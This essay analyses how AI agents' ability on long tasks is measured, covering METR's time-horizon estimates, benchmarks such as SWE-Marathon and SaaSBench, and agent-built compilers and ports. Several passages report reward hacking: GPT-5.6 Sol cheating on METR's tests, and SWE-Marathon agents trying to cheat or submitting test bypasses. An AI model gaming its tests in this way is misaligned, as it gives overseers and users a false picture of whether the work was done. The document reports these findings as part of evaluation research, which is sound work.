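In the third result, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which is rather encouraging for anyone who thinks agents are close to handling long projects. The fourth result seems absurd by comparison, because an agent that often completes five-hour tasks would be dependable only for the first 7 seconds of work.

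This is mostly a result of how the curve is fitted. METR's data constrain the curve best where tasks are plentiful and the agent sometimes fails. The 99% point is more than eleven doublings of task length below the 50% point, so a modest change in slope moves it a long way. If the slope, b, were 0.69 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would be almost 3 minutes, about 26 times longer. Also, when a model fails a few easy tasks for odd reasons, the logistic fit gives it a shallower slope, which implies poor reliability on all short tasks.

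METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result. A 99% horizon may not even exist. If one task in fifty has a faulty scoring program, no agent can succeed 99% of the time at any length. People also fail at trivial tasks, and METR's March analysis mentions research that puts their failure rate at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

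The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success bar doesn't show whether a model performs reliably, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. He is right about the 50% bar. The 80% horizon is a somewhat better guide to reliability, and METR finds that it has grown at a very similar rate from a lower level. METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability, but that is an extrapolation from two curves.

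### The series up to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. The table gives some later values on Time Horizon 1.1. The values for Claude Opus 4.5 and the models above it in the table date from January 2026, before a correction described below.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
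| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

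The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

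Changing the harness made less difference. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran five models in both on the original tasks. o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These shifts are small compared with the differences between generations of models, which is weak evidence against the idea that an agent's performance depends mostly on its harness. However, METR was comparing two fairly ordinary harnesses, not a crude one with an elaborate one.

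A subtler problem is that equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The new difficulty curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

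GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and that of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was about 40. Most of that tenfold gain was over the flat stretch, so it probably exaggerates the real progress. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the leading value rose from one hour to twelve, doubling every three months or so. That gain isn't exaggerated in the same way, because it was entirely on the part of the scale where human time and AI difficulty increase together.

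### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's time horizon. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy" in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

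With so few failures to fit the curve to, small statistical choices began to affect the estimates. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected one such choice, a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting program that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of a strong model's data come from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and a shallower curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore overstated the best models' horizons. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

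METR's March analysis of its own method also found that failures on very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail such tasks. The fit penalises failures on a logarithmic scale, so a failure to which the curve gave a 1 in 1,000 chance counts ten times as much as one to which it gave a 1 in 2 chance. The fitting program flattens the curve to reduce these large penalties. To test the effect, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

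For the same model, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single slope for all models, and it put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours. Most of the alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons. The published figures may therefore overstate how capable the best models were on long tasks and understate how reliable they were on short ones.

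A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the tasks whose text is public, mainly because of the model's scores on RE-Bench. It succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that its predecessor had always failed. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that the model does well on this type of problem in general, and sees the gap mainly as evidence of how noisy estimates from a small suite are.

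The human task times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Random errors like these tend to inflate a model's time horizon, because the tasks that look longest are more likely to have been overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against putting much weight on the exact number.

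The independent reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that horizons should be longer, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. If three people try a task and the slowest gives up, the recorded time comes from the two faster ones and is too short. Accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, about enough to offset METR's correction. I don't think the 12-hour estimate is clearly too high or too low, but it could quite possibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

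In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin argues that the human data is too poor to support any such number, because METR took its times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. That bias could make the models' horizons too low, however. If METR's contractors are unusually quick, an average professional would need longer for the same tasks, and the models' horizons in average-professional time would be higher. According to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

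The estimated growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and cause METR to underestimate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

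Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The model's 80% horizon, which Naam puts at 4 hours, is probably more informative because it is well within the suite's range. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so dependable performance was also improving quickly, at least by the 80% standard. Marcus's point that 50% is a low bar therefore doesn't account for the trend.

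### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests when METR assessed it in June 2026, which was a harder problem than a shortage of long tasks. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under a third treatment. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

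The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals more than 16 months of progress. The spread is so wide because, when a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve near the top of the suite depends on only a few failures. If some of those become successes, the curve crosses 50% at a task length far beyond the longest task in the suite. A value of 270 hours is nine times the length of that task.

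Counting a cheating run as a success may credit the agent with an ability it lacks. But an agent trained to get high scores may also cheat on tasks it could have completed honestly, so counting every such run as a failure could understate what it can do.

The low figure is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a long task and leave, because a false repair is no better than no repair. Someone worried about capable agents with bad aims has more reason to take the higher figures seriously, because fooling a scoring program can require skill, and an agent that does so has achieved something people tried to prevent. The horizon was meant to measure ability alone, but it works well only while agents try to do the task as intended.

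### The update of November 2026

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones. These arrived on 20 November in a new suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to test public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The paper's full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

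The new suite contains more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

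The two figures agree fairly well with the older series. If a working week is 40 hours, the leading horizon grew about elevenfold between GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That is 3.5 doublings in thirteen months, or one every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check because the two horizons were measured on different suites, but it gives no sign of a limit that the old suite's tasks were too short to reveal.

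Cotra's revised guess is that the time horizon will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. At the reported rate, a horizon of 40 hours in early September would grow to about 85 by the end of December, close enough to 100 that measurement error could determine whether the measured value passes it.

If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in spring 2028. The first of the five tests is to complete projects that take people months, so agents would then pass it about half the time on tasks of this kind. Extending the trend that far is a big assumption, because a year-long task has many more places to go wrong than a week-long one, and developers would have to keep finding ways to train agents for work that takes longer and longer to check.

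The new figures are also less solid than the old ones because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them is expensive, since a single attempt at a week-long task costs a week of a skilled person's wages and may fail. But when METR checked earlier estimates, it found that one in five was wrong by more than a factor of four. A task labelled 40 hours could easily take 15 or 100. Averaging over many tasks removes some of that error, but it doesn't correct a tendency for the estimates to be too high or too low overall. An overall error as large as the one in ErnestScribbler's test would put the true horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

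A constant bias would again leave the doubling time unchanged, but a bias that grows with task length is more worrying because it would distort the trend. People who estimate long projects tend to leave out complications, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the agents' progress look slower. A researcher who sees an agent finish a job easily might also underestimate its length, while one who writes a complicated task might overestimate how long a professional would spend on it. Only more human attempts at long tasks can show which of these errors dominates.

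So I take the November update as good evidence that the exponential growth continued through the autumn of 2026, fair evidence that the best agents can often complete well-specified tasks of several days, and weak evidence about whether the true time horizon is 20 hours or 80. Models did much worse on the tasks METR included to test judgement, so a rising time horizon on checkable tasks can conceal poor judgement.

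### What a time horizon leaves out

METR bases its task times on skilled people who have never seen the code before, don't know why the last team built it that way, and have nobody to ask. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and warns that its times probably overstate how long the work would take a professional who does it every day. According to Naam, the difference could be as much as tenfold, so a week of work by METR's measure might take half a day for an engineer who has maintained the system for years.

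Much of the apparent contradiction between benchmarks and experience comes from whose time is used to measure a task. Suppose the payments engineer from the earlier example could move the shop's records in 4 hours because she knows which tables matter, while a contractor would need 20. An agent that completes the job has done a 20-hour task by METR's standard but saved the shop 4 hours. The same effect would make agents look weaker in companies that estimate task length by their own experts' time. This may partly explain why agents at OpenAI complete only about 46% of research tasks that the company rates at two to four hours.

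METR's original tasks also never involved working with or competing against other agents, so the agent being tested never had to persuade a colleague to release data or discover that two departments wanted different things. Few tasks required using a scarce resource economically. Witkin notes, citing METR's own list of limitations, that few tasks punished mistakes. A coding agent in a test environment can run a bad command, read the error and try again. The same command on a live payments database could lose a day's orders, so the trial and error that scores well in the test would be dangerous there.

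Automatic scoring also excludes the vague goals that the second view emphasises. Lee observes that in real offices a goal may even change halfway through. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of running automatic tests. If a contractor's code passed every test but no maintainer would accept it, it would still count as a success in the time horizon calculation.

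A time horizon measured in one field also doesn't apply to others. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The same model could have a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon of a few minutes in another job.

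Software is probably near the top of that range because of how models are trained. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of these were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises. OpenAI has said that it targets these skills in its Codex models. Even if the company ignored METR's chart, that training would tend to raise its models' time horizons in software above those in other fields.

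## Software projects that take people weeks

A coding agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be almost certain to fail at a long project. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, one bad step ruins the result, and steps fail independently. The agent then gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts.

These odds are much better if the agent notices and repairs its errors. An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it completes them 90% of the time.

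Agents already repair most of their visible errors. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents working on very long software tasks and found that 8% to 13% of their tool calls returned an error. If one call in ten failed and every failure ended the run, an agent would complete 100 calls about once in 38,000 attempts. The median run had 2,347 steps, and some runs succeeded. A failed command usually does little harm, because the agent can try something else. Mistakes that produce no error message are more dangerous, such as a wrong early guess about how the system stores dates.

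### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's formula, t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks, so the horizon is a half-life. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has got through the first three hours of a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. Ord reasons that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps.

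Ord's formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was larger still for Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the earlier worked example. Its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. For a 16-hour task, the formula gives the model a 10% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 33%. The formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, predicts more success than METR's curve on short tasks and less on long ones.

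Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), adds a parameter, k, to Ord's original formula and is identical to it when k is 1. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Far from the horizon, k has a large effect on the success rate, as these values calculated from the formula show.

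| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on long projects and the agent on short ones. Ord also notes that k changed little as models improved. Newer models failed less at every stage of a task, but their success still declined with task length in the same way, unlike people's.

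Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curve can't show that agents become more dependable once they have settled into a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate drops by 27% over the first hour, but by only about 6% per hour between the fourth and the eighth. The hazard seems to be falling, although it is constant for each kind of task, because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks of four hours or more, so its remaining successes come almost entirely from the easy ones.

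Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, so the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice should be half the ordinary horizon. If the hazard falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, and requiring two successes should shorten the horizon by more than a factor of two. If the hazard rises, the horizon should shorten by less than that.

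METR's data suggest that horizons shorten less than a constant hazard would predict. Zhao cites a calculation that requiring four successes in four runs shortens them by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 on average, where a constant hazard would give 4. In Zhao's own analysis, no model's results clearly support a falling hazard. The results for the five leading models point to a rising hazard on METR's original suite, but on the newer suite the direction depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could be because agents get worse as they go, or only because tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

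For projects many times longer than an agent's horizon, these curves give success rates that differ by a factor of thousands. The only way to find out the actual rate is to give agents long projects.

### Four benchmarks of long projects

Researchers published at least four sets of such projects in 2026, and agents did badly on all of them.

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, from the programming language Go into Rust, with about 3,600 tests to check the result. Others are to build a working imitation of Slack or to write a C compiler. Most tasks come with some tests that the agent can run, but stricter hidden tests determine the score. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in all. The average run used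 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating the tests (reward hacking). In 10.2%, it submitted work containing a clear bypass, but the hidden checks caught every bypass the researchers identified.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 projects in fields from climate science to chip design. Each starts from a deliberately broken program or a complicated simulation. The grader gives partial credit for intermediate results, and a project counts as solved once the agent earns 95% of the available credit. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 projects that average more than 15,000 lines of existing code. To pass, an agent has to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that already worked.

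In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build complete business applications, such as billing or calendar systems. Each agent received a specification of about 4,400 lines and had to choose the structure, write the code, set up the database and leave the application running. Many of the 5,370 checks depend on earlier ones, so the grader skips the refund test, for example, if login fails.

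| Benchmark | Tasks | Size of a task | Strongest models tested | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40 to 400 expert hours | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Under 30% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 90-minute limit for the agent | Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.3% (Grok 4.5) |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | Over 1,000 expert minutes on average | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
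| SaaSBench | 30 | Specification of about 4,400 lines | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | 20.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The SaaSBench figure appears to be an average of partial credit, so the share of applications that an agent finished completely is probably lower. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and the newest models would probably do better, given how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose during 2026.

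The scores are low partly because people build these benchmarks from tasks that agents find hard. Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from real jobs, had Codex attempt the assignments, and threw out those it could do. They report that it handled most of the coursework and many project-sized tasks. Li and colleagues adjusted their projects until DeepSeek V4 Pro found them challenging. A benchmark built this way can rank models and show how they fail, but its average score doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at long projects in general. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 does worse on LongCLI-Bench than METR's results would suggest. METR's curve for the model predicts a success rate of about 45% on tasks of 1,000 minutes, nearly three times its LongCLI-Bench score.

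Time limits also lower the scores. On SWE-Marathon, agents had between 2 and 10 hours and did not know their limit. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has a 90-minute limit, and one model, MiniMax M3, used all of it on average. An agent that would have finished in two hours counts as a failure there, although many employers would be willing to wait.

### Where long runs go wrong

Much of the evidence shows agents failing early, whereas if small errors slowly accumulated, one would expect them to do well at first and go astray later. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the applications that two agents had built. In 63.5% of cases the application never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it opened but was structurally incomplete. Only 3.8% got far enough for mistakes in the business logic, such as how to calculate a refund, to become the main problem. On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed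 less than 30% of the required steps in 38% of its runs.

Some agents stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 worked on the SaaSBench applications for an average of 7 minutes and 36 steps in the open-source harness OpenHands, which is hardly enough time to read the specification and test the result. MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps in the same harness and scored slightly lower, so taking more steps didn't help on its own.

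The results on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench look different, perhaps because partial credit makes late failures visible. About 63% of runs made some progress without solving the project. Ninety runs earned between 75% and 95% of the credit, compared with 50 that solved the project. Requiring full marks would have cut Grok 4.5's score from 28.3% to 19.6%. Agents often came close to finishing but missed a few hard cases.

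A third pattern is repetition. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and often found an agent making a superficial repair, running the same command, getting the same error and starting again, without detecting that its plan was wrong. On SWE-Marathon, one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 42% of the runs with the least repetition and 3% of those with the most. Repetition is probably more often a symptom of failure than a cause, because an agent that can't solve a problem is more likely to try the same thing again.

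Desai and colleagues had a language model classify 526 failures from half of their tasks. In 42% the agent handed in code that didn't work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in another 15% it engaged in reward hacking. The classifier also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 runs. This mostly restates the result rather than explains it, since almost any agent that hands in faulty work has failed to find the fault. If the agent had written better tests, they might have exposed the defect, but they would not necessarily have enabled the agent to fix it.

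### Is a long task harder than its parts?

An agent can score low on long tasks simply because they have more steps to get right. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time. It should complete all four 41% of the time, since 0.8^4 is 0.41. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides the number of repairs is lowering its score. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, for instance, or a long history may distract the model from its goal.

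They propose measuring this gap with the "horizon residual":

horizon residual = ln (expected success rate / observed success rate)

The expected rate is the product of the same agent's success rates on each stage, measured separately with the earlier stages already completed correctly. In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual of zero means that compounding explains the whole decline. A negative residual means that the agent does better on the whole task than expected, perhaps because later stages reveal earlier mistakes in time to fix them.

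The calculation is simple, but the experiment is difficult because someone has to divide the project into stages and prepare a correct starting point for each. An agent may solve the second stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the prepared starting point for the third. The residual also depends on whether the agent starts each stage with a fresh context or a long history, and it doesn't show what caused a gap. For projects of a thousand steps, the expected success rate might be so close to zero that we would learn nothing from a failed run.

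Some existing results come close to this comparison. In ChainSWE, by Peng and colleagues, agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are success rates per bug, so the difference can't come from the chance of failure compounding over a series. The series averaged only about three bugs (304 bugs in 100 series), so an agent's earlier work can make the next job harder almost at once.

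Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs while building on their own changes, but they fixed 318 of those bugs when they started from correct code. Some of the 318 failures may have been due to chance rather than the agents' own changes, because an agent that tries the same bug twice will sometimes succeed only once.

Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, shows an even bigger contrast. Agents scored around 80% or more on separate milestones, but at most 38% when they worked through them continuously. Part of that decline is ordinary compounding, but the figures aren't enough to work out how much.

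Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied task length more directly. They lengthened short tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding steps or joining several tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs, success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. The sharp drop came after very few additions to website and robot tasks, and later for database and operating system tasks. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40. Many failures came from bad planning, often early in the run. Others came from forgetting, including cases in which an instruction was still in the agent's context but no longer affected what it did.

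This is suggestive evidence that long tasks are harder than the sum of their parts. But Wang and colleagues don't compare the drop with what the success rates on single parts would predict, so it could come from extra difficulty, from the risk of failure compounding across parts, or from both. They also tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were much weaker than the agents people used for large projects in 2026.

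### A compiler, a browser and a port of Bun

While agents were failing these benchmarks, a few companies and programmers used them to produce very large programs.

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

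Carlini left the programming to the agents and put most of his own effort into their tests and working environment. Compilers are unusually easy to test, because large collections of test programs exist and an established compiler, GCC, gives the right output for any program. Compiling the kernel was harder because it is one enormous job, and all 16 agents kept running into the same fault. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different fault.

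The compiler had serious limits. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Soon after the release, users reported that even a "hello world" program failed on some computers because the compiler couldn't find standard files.

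Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, had tried a larger project in January. Its report, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, says that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. People designed the system, in which some agents planned and others carried out the tasks. Cursor said its experiments used trillions of tokens but didn't say how much they cost. The agents could consult the published web standards, which describe how a browser should behave but don't identify which line of code is wrong. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't compile, and Cursor had to fix this before others could try the browser, so the number of lines is poor evidence of success on its own.

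In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript outside a browser. The port took 11 days and came to 535,496 lines, or almost 49,000 a day. Someone reading one line per second would need more than 13 hours to get through each day's output, so people could not have carefully reviewed every line. Confidence in such a port has to come mainly from running it. A port is much easier to check this way than a new program, because the original already works and anyone unsure what the new version should do can compare the two.

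### How much feedback explains

Bias in both the benchmarks and the large projects explains part of the apparent contradiction between them. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are difficult for agents. Companies choose their own demonstrations, can restart or redirect them, and have little reason to publicise failures.

Demonstrations and benchmarks also measure different things. SWE-Marathon includes almost the same job as Carlini's project, a C compiler written in Rust, with 896 tests that compare its behaviour with GCC's. The benchmark gives an agent at most 10 hours, and a run can cost hundreds of dollars. Carlini's agents had two weeks and almost $20,000, and he could improve the tests when the agents got stuck. A compiler that handles most programs is a remarkable demonstration, but it fails a benchmark that requires everything to work.

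Feedback seems to be the other large difference, and the best evidence comes from LongCLI-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks on an average attempt, and 25% at least once in three independent attempts. When Feng and colleagues instead gave it the test results after each round and let it continue, it had passed 55% by the third round. Both conditions allowed three tries, so the extra 30 percentage points came from knowing what was wrong and building on earlier work. GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 20% to 40% in the same comparison. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, and the agent saw results from the tests used to score it, which is more help than most projects provide.

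Human guidance added little more. When people wrote the plan and intervened about twice per task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.7%, only one or two tasks more than with test results alone. Feng and colleagues call the gains from self-correction "marginal" in their summary and recommend closer collaboration between people and agents, but their results support good automatic feedback almost as strongly.

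Feedback of this kind helps an agent repair a larger share of its errors, and the opening arithmetic showed how much that share matters. It also explains why a detailed specification isn't enough, contrary to the second view of coding agents, which predicts that long tasks succeed when the specification is precise. On SaaSBench, agents had thousands of lines of requirements and a list of clarifications, but no test suite. They could have written tests or tried out the application themselves, yet most of what they built never ran properly.

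Still, access to tests doesn't guarantee success. Most SWE-Marathon tasks provided some, but agents failed at least 70% of the time. A few visible tests can leave many faults undetected, and an agent may not know how to fix the faults it does see. Carlini's trick with GCC helped because it narrowed down where a fault was, which a simple failure message often doesn't do.

Agents can also generate some of their own feedback. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner, a worker and a separate evaluator, much like the Anthropic harness described earlier. The worker starts each small job with a fresh context, and the planner chooses the next job from the evaluator's findings, not from the worker's own report. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the harness raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks that combine several kinds of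 interface, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on a set of command-line tasks. These are the developers' own results. The harness changes memory and planning as well as checking, so the gain can't be attributed to checking alone.

The effects of feedback, time and money are hard to separate in the large projects, because those projects had plenty of at least two of them. One way to test this would be to give two groups of agents the SWE-Marathon compiler task with two weeks and $20,000. One group would have Carlini's tests, and the other would have only the written definition of the C language. If both groups succeeded, the benchmark's time limits would be the main reason for its low scores. If only the group with tests succeeded, how much agents can do on long projects would depend largely on whether someone had already built a reliable way to check the work.

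## How often agents finish real work without help

When researchers at OpenAI gave a coding agent a job that would take a person two to four hours, the agent finished it without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% of the time in October, by the company's estimate. For jobs of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. These were jobs that someone at the company wanted done, rather than benchmark tasks written to test agents.

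OpenAI is a favourable setting for the agents in some ways, because its staff know them well, spend heavily on them and choose which jobs to delegate. A developer elsewhere might get worse results from the same model, although plenty of commercial programming is easier than AI research.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first published such figures on 6 September 2026 and updated them on 18 November. In the basic method, described in the September post, OpenAI takes sessions in which its research staff, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, used coding agents. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. An AI agent then classifies the sessions by looking for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50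 people.

OpenAI's human times are all estimates. METR's worst estimates were off by more than a factor of four, and if some of OpenAI's are as far off, a three-hour task could easily be in the wrong band. Each band probably contains many tasks much shorter or longer than its label.

Excluding uncertain outcomes could bias the success rates in either direction. Suppose 100 tasks have a known outcome, 46 of them successes, and another 25 are unclear. If all the unclear ones failed, the true rate is 37%, and if they all succeeded, it is 57%. Either is possible for a given task, because a researcher may end a session without comment after giving up on the agent or after getting a good answer.

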